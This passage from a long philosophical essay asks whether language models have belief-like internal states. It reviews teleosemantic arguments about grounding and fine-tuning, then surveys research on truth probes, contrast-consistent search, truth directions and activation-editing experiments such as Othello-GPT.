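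Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a fairly marginal procedure and isn't why language models are so impressive, so it would be odd if it made the difference between having states about the world and having none. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters. Many simple animals have states with content, and a complicated system could produce remarkable outputs without any. This seems right, but their argument still needs evidence about particular states. If a state that tracks the capital of Poland formed during pretraining, and no judge ever compared two answers about Poland, it is unclear how fine-tuning could have given that state a function. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the argument may apply only to subjects on which the judges emphasised accuracy. The same model could then have grounded states about medicine and ungrounded ones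 about Polish cities.

Like the historical theories we applied to Swampman, their account allows two models with identical weights to differ in content, even if both were trained. Suppose one model happened to reach through pretraining alone the weights that another reached only after fine-tuning. The first model would lack any content that the second owed to fine-tuning. So we could not learn everything about what a model's states represent by examining its weights and activations.

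Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining alone may sometimes be enough. There are vastly more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network that keeps track of the situation can predict text more efficiently than one that memorises sentences. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. It received neither the rules nor a picture of the board, but its activations encoded whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". When researchers edited the activations to flip a piece, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board.

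This is good evidence that the network uses a state that tracks the board. It is less clear that the board lies beyond the text, because a list of moves completely determines the position and a computer can generate such lists without a physical board. A sceptic could therefore say that the network tracks a complicated property of the list. Ordinary writing is also much less orderly than a game, so Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this argument to work only in limited domains.

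### When a match with the world counts

Williams starts instead from structural correspondence, the map-like kind of match in Shea's account. Researchers have found many such correspondences in language models. Abdou and colleagues compared three models' activations for colour words with a standard three-dimensional map of the colours and found a modest but statistically significant match. Gurnee and Tegmark found that a simple probe could read the locations of places and the dates of events from a model's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein draw on probe evidence and structural theories to argue that activations refer to things in the world and have truth conditions.

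Williams thinks a match by itself shows too little, because it has at least two other explanations:

- It may be a coincidence. Structures match very easily, as we saw when each place on the robot's map could stand for a different one.
- It may be a side effect. People use words like "turquoise" and "navy" in patterns that partly reflect how the colours look. If a model's activations match those patterns of use, they will also match the colours to some extent, even if only the patterns of use help the model to do anything.

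To rule out these explanations, we need to show that the model exploits its correspondence with the world, as Shea requires. This partly means showing that the model's processing responds to the internal relation. Slight differences in hue between neurons, for example, might by chance mirror something in the environment, but the brain couldn't exploit this correspondence because nothing in it responds to those hues.

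Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found evidence that language models do respond to some relations between activations. When a model answers a question about the capital of Poland, certain layers add a vector that changes its likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector as the model was about to name China, it answered "Beijing" instead, and with Somalia it answered "Mogadishu". For capitals, the method had no effect in 37% of cases.

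The system's success must also depend on how well its internal structure matches the world. Distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but this wouldn't help the frog catch flies. The worry about the octopus applies here too. If a language model's only task is to produce likely words, it's hard to see how a match with the geography of Poland could matter to its success.

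Williams answers that we can describe what the model does in more than one way. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people still write that the capital is Warsaw. A model that answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Williams decides which task a model has by looking at what its training stabilised. Pretraining rewards likely words even when they are false. Human feedback can reward answers because they are true, so a model trained this way can have a task that concerns Poland, even though it reads and writes only text.

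We can't tell from the task alone how the model performs it. A purely pretrained model might work out the real capital as a step towards predicting what a badly informed writer would say, while a fine-tuned model might get its true answers from word statistics. Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, "Canberra", and "Nigeria" probably occurs more often with "Lagos" than with its capital, "Abuja". Researchers could adjust a layer's activations to match either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which change improved the model's performance more. Better performance would mean more probable outputs for a purely pretrained model, and more truthful outputs for a model trained with human feedback to be accurate.

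Chen and colleagues did something close to this. They used a probe to estimate what a model's activations for a city should be, given the city's coordinates, and then pushed the activations towards or away from that estimate. Pushing them away made the models much worse at saying which country the city was in, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. But these models weren't trained on human feedback, so by Williams's standard the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were, not how accurate. They also didn't compare this effect with the effect of changing how well the activations match word statistics, so the side-effect explanation is still possible.

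### Facts or people's beliefs about them

Both accounts rely on human feedback to connect a model with the facts. But the people who judge a model's answers choose the ones they believe to be true, and they may be wrong. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) uses this gap to argue from teleosemantics against the claim that language models represent the world. It concludes that the states of pretrained models represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly argues that models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply their training text and feedback, and that those people can easily distort those truths.

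Suppose our engineer also runs a chatbot that reads messages from the city's residents and reports each day whether it rained. Raters approve or reject its reports. They judge by the pavement, and so believe that it rained on all 250 days when the pavement was wet, including the 50 when the cleaner wetted it. The residents' messages contain enough clues to tell rain from the cleaner. We can compare a version of the chatbot that reports rain exactly when it rained with one that reports rain exactly when the raters believe it did:

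| Kind of day | Days | Raters approve the version that follows the rain | Raters approve the version that follows their beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, pavement wet | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| No rain, cleaner wets the pavement | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| No rain, pavement dry | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 1,000 |

Training will favour the version that follows the raters' beliefs, and its match with those beliefs explains its success. On a teleosemantic theory, the state behind its reports therefore means something like "people think it rained". After the cleaner's visit, the state is true if it means that people think it rained, but false if it means that it rained.

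Fine-tuning need not always have this result. If the raters checked a reliable rain gauge, both versions would win approval on all 1,000 days, and we couldn't tell from the approvals which of the two contents the state had. A defender of world-directed content could then say that the raters believed it had rained because it had rained, so the rain explains the approvals. Each approval would still depend on a belief, but adults also rely on their own beliefs when they correct a child who is learning the word "bird", and it would be strange to conclude from this that she can think only about what adults consider to be birds.

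The comparison is imperfect because a child also gets other kinds of feedback. If she wrongly believes that an animal is tame, it may bite her, whatever the adults think. A chatbot corrected only by raters has no such check. The challenge therefore seems strongest where raters share a mistake, as they did about the cleaning days. Where their beliefs are reliable, more depends on which link in the causal chain we think explains the model's success, the same problem we had with the frog.

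*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a model can have at least one competence relevant to the world, understanding, without having states directed at the world. If that is right, a model's success on questions about the world is not enough to show that it represents the world.

### Do the words themselves mean anything?

A model's outputs might refer to things even if its internal states don't. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) explains that Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words a model receives already have a history of referring to things, rather than being bare shapes. On their view, a word refers to something because of how a community has used it, so a speaker who knows very little about the mathematician Peano can still refer to him by name. Koch uses Saul Kripke's theory of names to argue that a model's outputs can inherit reference in the same way, at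 least for proper names and some related terms.

This is a plausible account of how "Warsaw" can refer to Warsaw when a chatbot produces it. It works less well for a name the model has just invented, which has no earlier uses to inherit reference from. Rhee accepts that words can inherit reference but thinks this leaves too much unexplained. We also need to know how a model draws on the right associations in context, for example when it distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas.

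We also learn little about belief-like states from inherited reference. A photocopy of a letter about Peano refers to Peano, but nobody thinks the photocopier has a state about him. Grindrod likewise argues that a model's outputs can have linguistic meaning even if the model has no mental content. Linguistic meaning would be enough for a user who wants to know whether the sentence on the screen is true, but it wouldn't help an engineer who wants to find out what the model itself takes to be true.

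Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the outputs have even this kind of meaning. They argue that a speaker's intentions are needed to determine what words mean. In "I'll meet you at the bank", the speaker's intention determines whether "bank" means a river bank or a building. They think this generalises, because any expression has many possible interpretations. They also argue that language models lack the required intentions and other attitudes, since a system trained purely on text has no information about the things it would have to mean.

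Their claim about intentions is more convincing for ambiguous words than for language in general. An intention can select one of the meanings that "bank" already has, but it doesn't follow that every use of "Warsaw" needs an intention to connect it with the city. Mandelkern and Linzen would say that the community has already made that connection. The claim also couldn't apply to all internal states, because intentions have contents themselves, and if each of those contents had to be fixed by a further intention, the series would never end.

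The claim that models lack information about things depends on how we answer the grounding problem. If text carries information about Warsaw, as the argument from testimony suggests, then a model trained only on text has some information about Warsaw. The model might still lack intentions for other reasons, such as having no stable aims.

### Cameras, tools and rewards from the world

By 2026, many AI systems were much less like the octopus, because they could take in images, search for information, run code or control a robot. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that access to images or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for solving the grounding problem.

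One example is CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Images help with the objection about absent things, because a caption that mentions a coconut usually accompanies a picture of one. But CLIP's training rewards only the correct pairing of pictures and words, so it may not have favoured any state for tracking coconuts themselves, rather than patterns that pictures and captions of coconuts tend to share.

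Giving a language model a robot body doesn't necessarily supply the missing history. In the SayCan system, a language model breaks a request for help with a spilled drink into steps, such as finding a sponge, and a robot carries them out. The robot's successes and failures never changed the language model, so on Coelho Mollo and Millière's view the body added nothing to what the model's states were about. For a later system, RT-2, developers trained the model itself to control a robot, which plausibly favoured states that carried information about objects the robot had to handle. In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière add as further examples Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which are trained on images and language together with the robot's own movements.

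Tools raise the same issue. If the engineer lets the chatbot consult a rain gauge, its reports will match the rain more closely. But unless she trains it further, the history that gave its states their functions doesn't change. Now suppose a program rewards the chatbot whenever its report matches the gauge, and the gauge is always right. The version that follows the rain gets 1,000 rewards, and the version that follows the raters' beliefs gets 950. Training now favours the facts over what people think about them, which largely answers the ICML challenge for this state. The chatbot's task is also clearly about the weather, even if it still reads and writes only text.

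A critic could say that the state now represents the gauge's reading, so the distance problem remains. Rewards of this kind also support attributing only states about the things the rewards depend on. Rewarding a model for writing code that passes automated tests may favour states about what the code does, but it gives no reason to credit the model with states about Polish cities.

These changes matter less to the arguments about outputs. If a system's words inherit reference from a community, they can do so whether or not the system has a camera. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still argue that meaning requires intentions, but if a system was trained on images and actions, they couldn't deny that it has intentions on the grounds that it learned only from text. An agent that makes plans and sticks to them, like the party planner in Smallville, is also a better candidate for having intentions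 than a system that only predicts text.

When a system has several parts, it may be hard to say which part has the content. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the language model, a planning module or an extended loop of tool use. For example, if a separate program reads the rain gauge and saves the result in a file, the state that best tracks the rain may be in the file.

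They also suggest that AI systems may have states whose contents don't match human concepts. If the robot were rewarded only for keeping parcels dry, in a city with leaky pipes and overflowing gutters, it could develop a single state for anything that might soak a parcel from above. An engineer who took that state to mean "rain" would think the robot was mistaken whenever it responded to an overflowing gutter on a dry day, even though the state was true.

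## Which internal states of language models correlate with truth?

The robot's W concerns one street. Researchers have looked inside language models for a more general state, one that differs between true and false sentences on any subject. Such a state might show what a model takes to be true even when its answers are misleading.

Training a model only to predict the next token doesn't rule out belief-like states. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, suggest that telling true sentences from false ones might even help with prediction. They don't claim that it must, because in some environments creatures do better with inaccurate beliefs or with none.

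### How truth could help prediction

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, describe one way tracking truth could help a language model predict text. They suggest that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Someone who calls the moon landing a hoax, for example, is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore better predict what follows.

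They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled the events mentioned. About 2.1% of the labels were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both have the label 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%. This is fairly weak evidence, because these labels normally record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a strike was called off would contain a "certain-false" event but no false statement.

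Most of the paper uses invented data, which makes the mechanism easier to see. Each training example consists of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ and are otherwise chosen at random.

Suppose half the examples are correct and there are a great many possible attributes. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores the first pair should always give "British" a probability of about 0.5. A model that checks the first pair can do better. After "Paris" it can be nearly certain of "British", and after "Rome" it can spread its guesses evenly. With very many attributes, the average saving in prediction loss is

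> −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

This comes to 1 bit when half the examples are correct, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The network can do this without any built-in notion of truth. In the simplest version, attention adds a contribution from the subject to one from the attribute. If the two belong together, the contributions partly cancel, so a true pair leaves a shorter vector than a false one. The network then rescales every vector to the same length, which allows a flat boundary to separate true pairs from false ones and makes the network's next prediction more confident after a true pair.

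In the main experiment, a one-layer network learned 512 facts from data in which 99% of the examples were correct. It memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, but still predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty after a false first pair. A simple classifier could separate true from false using the network's activations only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the network became less confident after false pairs. This timing suggests that training favoured the separation because it improved prediction, which is the kind of evidence a teleosemantic theory requires. The separation still appeared when 99.9% of the examples were correct, but not when all of them were.

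Small networks trained on ordinary English sentences went through the same two phases. Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). When they put two false sentences before a factual one, the model assigned the correct ending a probability about 4.5 times lower than after true sentences. They partly reversed this by shifting the model's activations from the average for false sentences towards the average for true ones.

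In the invented data, however, the "true" attribute is the one that occurs most often with a subject. If most of the training text gave Sydney as Australia's capital, "Sydney" would count as true. The two attributes in each example are also either both correct or both random, so the useful state could mean "this statement is true" or "this text is reliable". Ravfogel and colleagues think their mechanism is probably only one of the ways such a state can arise.

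### A supervised probe and the word "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built an early probe for truth in 2023. They assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, such as "The giant anteater uses walking for locomotion" (true) and "Alan Turing invented the power loom" (false). According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they ran the statements through two language models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, and recorded the activations at five of each model's 32 layers. They trained a small neural network to label the statements as true or false from these activations. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth to check that it wasn't just learning about animals or inventions.

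Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and an extra set of statements about capital cities. Their probes were right on between 69% and 97% of statements about a topic they hadn't been trained on. (The 97% was for capitals, which overlapped heavily with the training statements about cities.) That looks like a general representation of truth. But when Levinstein and Herrmann tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy collapsed:

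| Topic | Original statements | Negated statements, no negations in training | Negated statements, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

(The ranges cover three layers of the model.)

Guessing would be right about half the time. The probes in the third column were not trained on negations, and *Truth is Universal* (2024) notes that Azaria and Mitchell had also trained only on affirmative statements. This is a weaker explanation for the results in the last column, where the probes had been trained on some negations. For the test on scientific facts, for example, Levinstein and Herrmann trained the probes on the affirmative versions of the same facts and on 550 negated statements about companies, but the probes still did only slightly better than guessing.

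A probe that is right only 37% of the time is still detecting something, perhaps how closely words like "earth", "orbit" and "sun" are associated. In affirmative sentences, a close association is a good sign of truth. Adding "not" reverses the truth value but leaves much of the association in place.

### Searching without labels

A supervised probe learns to predict the labels people give it, including any mistaken ones. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no labels. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be correct answers to a clear-cut question.

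The researchers took a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and gave the model two versions, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". They subtracted the average activations of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and did the same for the "no" versions, so that the probe wouldn't simply detect the last word. The probe then turned each version's activations into a number between 0 and 1, which was supposed to be the probability that the answer was true. If p⁺ is the number for "yes" and p⁻ the number for "no", training minimises the average of this sum:

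> (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which penalises a probe that won't commit itself. Some examples show why the method needs both:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
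| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The confidence loss stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for every statement, and the consistency loss stops it from outputting 0 for all of them. The last two rows also show why we shouldn't read the probe's outputs as the model's credences. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, training pushes an output of 0.6 towards 0.99 however uncertain the model may be.

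Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics and simple stories. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the datasets. For the other five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that "yes" and "no" were equally common, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The formula doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". The researchers used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, so a CCS probe can't score below 50%.

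They also tried to mislead the models by beginning the prompt with questions answered incorrectly. This had little effect on most of the models. The exception was UnifiedQA, where the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result, from only one model, suggests that information about the right answers can remain in the activations when the output is wrong.

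Levinstein and Herrmann then applied CCS to simple statements and their negations in LLaMA 30b. The probes achieved very low losses but were right only 50–57% of the time. In two of the three layers, they had mostly learned to detect the word "not". At one layer, they gave affirmative statements an average of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01, whether or not the statements were true. Subtracting the averages should have prevented this, but it didn't. A better correction might not be enough either, because once we remove the most prominent difference between the two versions, the next most prominent need not be truth (*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, 2024).

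Levinstein and Herrmann also object in principle that a probe could satisfy the rules of probability just as well by tracking "true and commonly believed" as by tracking truth. The probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is always 1. The same holds if "commonly believed" is replaced with any other property a sentence can have. The coherence criterion discussed earlier has the same weakness, since the sentences true in an imaginary world can also satisfy it.

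### Truth directions

Marks and Tegmark (2023) used simpler sentences and a simpler probe in *The Geometry of Truth*. We can treat a list of activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A truth direction is a direction in this space along which true statements separate from false ones. The simplest way to look for one is to subtract the average position of the false statements from the average position of the true ones. The probe scores a new statement by measuring how far its activations lie along that direction.

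Marks and Tegmark studied three sizes of LLaMA-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. To find where the model might store a statement's truth value, they first gave it "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked for a label, TRUE or FALSE. They then replaced some of its activations with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacing the activations at the last word and the full stop moved the answer towards TRUE, so they studied those.

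"The Geometry of Truth" used short, uncontroversial statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with negated and combined versions. In the two larger models it tested, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were over 95% accurate on Spanish words. "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" has little in common with "The Spanish word 'nariz' means 'giraffe'" except that both are false, so this result is much better evidence of a general representation than success with a new topic in the same format.

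However, the directions for different kinds of statement didn't always match. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements with "larger than" separated in the opposite direction from those with "smaller than", but in the 70-billion-parameter model both separated in the same direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract properties, while smaller ones may represent something closer to association. Training a probe on statements together with their opposites made it more accurate on other datasets.

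Marks and Tegmark also tested whether their probes were detecting probable text instead of truth. Probable text can be false, especially in negated sentences. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, though it makes the sentence false. They trained other probes on text that made no factual claims and ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where probable sentences tended to be false. The truth probes did well on such datasets, so they can't have been detecting probability alone.

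To see whether the directions affected the model's answers, Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations of false statements towards truth and those of true statements towards falsity. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labelled the false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labelled true ones, or the reverse. All the test statements were about Spanish words:

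| Source of the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe, finds the boundary that best separates the two groups. Its probes were about as accurate as the simpler ones, but in the 13-billion-parameter model their directions had much less effect on the answers. So two probes can detect truth about equally well even when only one probe's direction has much effect on the output.

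In the last row, the direction from likely and unlikely text was a poor guide to truth in general, but shifting activations along it still changed many of the model's labels. Marks and Tegmark suspect that this is because true statements about Spanish words are also much more likely text than false ones. They couldn't fully explain the result, but it shows that a direction can strongly affect a model's TRUE and FALSE labels without being a truth direction. They also acknowledge that their statements are too uncontroversial to distinguish being true from being commonly believed or easy to verify.

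### Where truth directions fail

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that results depend heavily on where in a model researchers look and what they ask it. They tested four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and reported most fully on Llama 3.1 8B. Their factual tasks ranged from "The city of Paris is in France" to "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", and their arithmetic tasks from 37 + 15 = 52 to calculations with three operations.

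They evaluated their probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe always ranks the false statement higher.

From the fourth of the model's 32 layers onwards, probes trained on simple statements about cities were almost perfect on similar statements. But in layers 4 to 10, they scored close to 0 on negated statements. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked for both. This difference between layers probably explains some of the earlier disagreement. *Truth is Universal* reported, based on layer 12, that truth occupies two dimensions, one of which reverses for negated sentences. Poulis and colleagues found that both dimensions were about equally important in that layer, but that the one unaffected by negation became dominant in later layers.

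Truth directions were much weaker when the model had to compute the answer. A probe trained on single sums generalised well to facts about cities, with an average score of 0.96 at layer 25, but did much worse on sums with two operations and worse again with three. Performance also fell on counting statements. Probes did well on statements about two cities, where the model can just check both, but a probe trained on those statements scored only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the information was partly there, but in a form that the first probe couldn't detect.

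The best direction for reading truth also depended on the instructions in the prompt. When the prompt asked whether a statement about a city was correct, this direction was almost at right angles to the best one without the question. Some probes trained without the question did much worse when the researchers added it, but probes trained on arithmetic worked better on facts about cities when the question was included.

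The method may explain some of this. Poulis and colleagues used only linear probes on the last token, so they could have missed a truth value that the model stores in a more complicated way. The harder statements were also longer. The researchers didn't compare the probes' results with the models' own answers, so we can't tell whether a probe failed on a difficult sum because it couldn't detect the right answer in the model or because the answer wasn't there.

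### One notion of correctness or several

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, looked for directions in a model's activations that separate right answers from wrong ones. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average activations for the wrong answers from those for the right answer, then averaged the differences. To answer a new multiple-choice question, they chose the option whose activations lay furthest along the resulting direction. Comparing right answers with no answer worked much worse, apparently because the direction then captured the presence of an answer more than its correctness.

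They tested five Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the method was right on 45–80% of questions, compared with 35–48% when choosing the option the model gave the highest probability. On TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, accuracy rose from 29–40% to 72–81%. These results required a separate direction for each test. In the three smallest models, the direction from the science questions raised TruthfulQA scores by only 5 to 13 points and lowered scores by 11 to 27 points on HellaSwag, where the model has to pick the most natural continuation of a passage.

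The directions for science questions, school biology and TruthfulQA were mostly close to perpendicular to each other. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, most pairs scored below 0.17, though a few in Gemma and the larger Qwen model reached about 0.3. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that language models have geometrically independent subspaces for different notions of correctness.

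Their own results seem to count against a strong version of this claim. In the smallest Qwen model, the directions for science and biology scored below 0.16, but the science direction still improved biology scores by 20 points. Two directions can therefore be nearly at right angles and still carry much of the same information. The TruthfulQA direction may also track something other than truth. Armstrong and colleagues describe it as separating calibrated answers from overconfident ones. If the right answers on TruthfulQA tend to be more cautious, a state that tracked caution would do well on that test but help little with science questions.

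The method was also much less effective outside multiple choice. When used to judge single answers to science questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the model's own probabilities. When used to choose among answers that a model had written freely, its accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% for the model's default answer. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the difference in format, since they had found the direction using short answers in a fixed layout.

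### What a successful probe shows

A successful probe shows that activations carry information about which statements in a dataset are true. With Marks and Tegmark's controls, it can also show that the information isn't just about how probable the text is. The best results so far are for simple facts that a model can recall, in models much smaller than the leading ones of 2026. Poulis and colleagues leave open whether larger models have the same limits, and Marks and Tegmark found that truth directions became more general as models got larger.

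A state's correlation with truth doesn't show that the state means "true", because other properties nearly coincide with truth in the usual datasets. Levinstein and Herrmann list one such property, "true or asserted in textbooks", which is another case of the disjunction problem. If a truth probe classifies textbook errors as true, this property will fit the probe's record better than "true" does, just as "rain or street cleaner" fits W's record better than "rain".

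Uncontroversial test sentences don't distinguish truth from common belief, just as the 950 days in the robot's record when the cleaner didn't come don't distinguish the two readings of W. Negated sentences allowed researchers to separate truth from association when testing probes. To separate truth from common belief, they would need statements that most people get wrong but to which the researchers know the right answers. The more obscure or disputed a statement is, the harder it is to label.

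Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly might not tell us what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. When the uncle expects a price to rise, the forecaster predicts it will fall. The forecaster gets all his information from his uncle, and his forecasts are accurate, but they don't describe what his uncle believes. The uncle still buys the stocks he expects to go up.

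## Do models use these states as beliefs are used?

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. Suppose the delivery robot's motor runs cooler in the rain. An engineer could then infer the weather from the motor's temperature, perhaps as accurately as from W, but nothing in the robot responds to that temperature. If she warms the motor on a rainy day, the robot still takes the covered route, but if she switches W off, it takes the direct one.

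To find out whether a state has the role of a belief, researchers have to change it and see what else changes. This is easier with a language model than with a brain, because researchers can stop the computation at any layer, edit the activations and let the remaining layers run as usual.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three conditions that part of a language model must meet to represent a property, such as whether a word is plural:

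- Information: its activations vary with the property.
- Use: the rest of the model relies on that information.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can indicate the property when it is absent, or fail to indicate it when it is present.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment that bears on all of these conditions. After "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If researchers edit the activations for "these" from plural to singular and "apple" becomes more likely, the model was using the information about number, and the edit has made it treat a plural word as singular. The temperature of the robot's motor, by contrast, meets only the information condition.

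### Editing the board

The best-known success of this method is Othello-GPT, a network trained on written records of Othello games. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank. The probes misclassified 1.7% of squares, or about one per board.

A probe's success in recovering the board position doesn't by itself show that the network represents the board. The network's activations may record only the list of moves, and the probe may have learned the rules of Othello during its own training and used them to compute the position. Goldstein and Levinstein use this possibility to explain why probing needs to be combined with intervention.

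In Othello, a player must place a disc so that a line of the opponent's discs is trapped between two of the player's own. If a row reads *mine, yours, yours, empty*, the player can move to the empty square. If the first disc were also *yours*, that row would no longer allow the move. Editing the network's state for a single square should therefore change which moves it predicts, and we can work out the change beforehand from the rules. As we saw, the predictions did change to fit the edited board, even when the predicted moves were illegal on the real one. This also worked for positions that no legal sequence of moves could produce, so the network can't simply have memorised which moves tend to follow which.

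This is about the clearest case there is under Harding's conditions. After the edit, the network makes the mistakes we would expect from a player who had misread one square.

But the result depends on researchers probing for the right property. Friedman and Duede point out that labelling the discs "black" and "white" gives very different results from labelling them "mine" and "yours". A black disc is "mine" when the network predicts Black's move and "yours" when it predicts White's, so a simple probe trained on colours may miss information that the network stores relative to the player to move. They worry that probes for truth could be just as sensitive to the choice between labels like "true" and "reasonable".

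A network can also predict well without a fully coherent model of what it predicts. Vafa and colleagues (2024), whose work Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, proposed tests for this based on a theorem about formal languages, which says that two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both. If two lists of Othello moves produce the same board, with the same player to move, a network that tracks the board should allow the same next moves after each. If the lists produce boards that allow different continuations, the network should distinguish them. They applied such tests to games, navigation and logic puzzles, and found that networks that did well on existing measures varied in how coherent their internal models were.

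Similarly, the robot might choose good streets on most trips but treat the market as two different places, depending on which way it had come. We couldn't then explain all of its successes by saying that it had an accurate map. Othello-GPT may be a mixed case, since Goldstein and Levinstein cite evidence that it uses a patchwork of rules of thumb alongside its model of the board.

### The four criteria together

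Othello-GPT has one narrow task and a board with an exact state. The most direct test so far of belief-like states about things in general is the study by Mendozza and Søgaard, who measured language models against the criteria of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, the running list of numbers for each token that every layer adds its results to. They also trained linear probes on individual attention heads, the units within a layer that each carry their own information from earlier tokens.

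| Criterion | Finding |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Large models were strongly sensitive to truth |
| Use | Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed later behaviour |
| Coherence | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects |

The results were most encouraging for individual attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that these heads fit some standard accounts of belief, including minimal functionalism, which is roughly the view that a state is a belief if it does enough of what beliefs do.

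The result on uniformity needs some care, because a probe can create some of the uniformity it finds. Suppose a model uses two unrelated codes, one for cities and one for sums. True and false statements about cities differ only in the first number of an activation, and true and false sums differ only in the second:

| Statement | First number | Second number | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, about a city | +1 | 0 | +1 |
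| False, about a city | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| True, a sum | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| False, a sum | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The model has no single state for truth, even though a probe that adds the two numbers labels every statement correctly and so seems to have found a single truth direction. Steering along that direction would alter both codes at once. Testing the probe on a subject absent from its training data would help to reveal the separate codes, because if the model encoded truth about that subject in a third number, the probe would do no better than chance.

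Moderate coherence is harder to interpret. People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either, as Herrmann and Levinstein note. But if a model accepts a claim and rejects an obvious consequence of it, we can't explain the model's behaviour by saying it believes the claim, unless we also know when it will act on that claim.

### What an intervention proves

Switching W on sends the robot under cover, but so would switching on a command to take the covered route, even if that command carried no information about the weather. The same doubt applies to steering a language model. When Marks and Tegmark pushed activations along a truth direction, models changed their TRUE and FALSE labels. The direction might encode what the model treats as true, or only a tendency to produce one label or the other.

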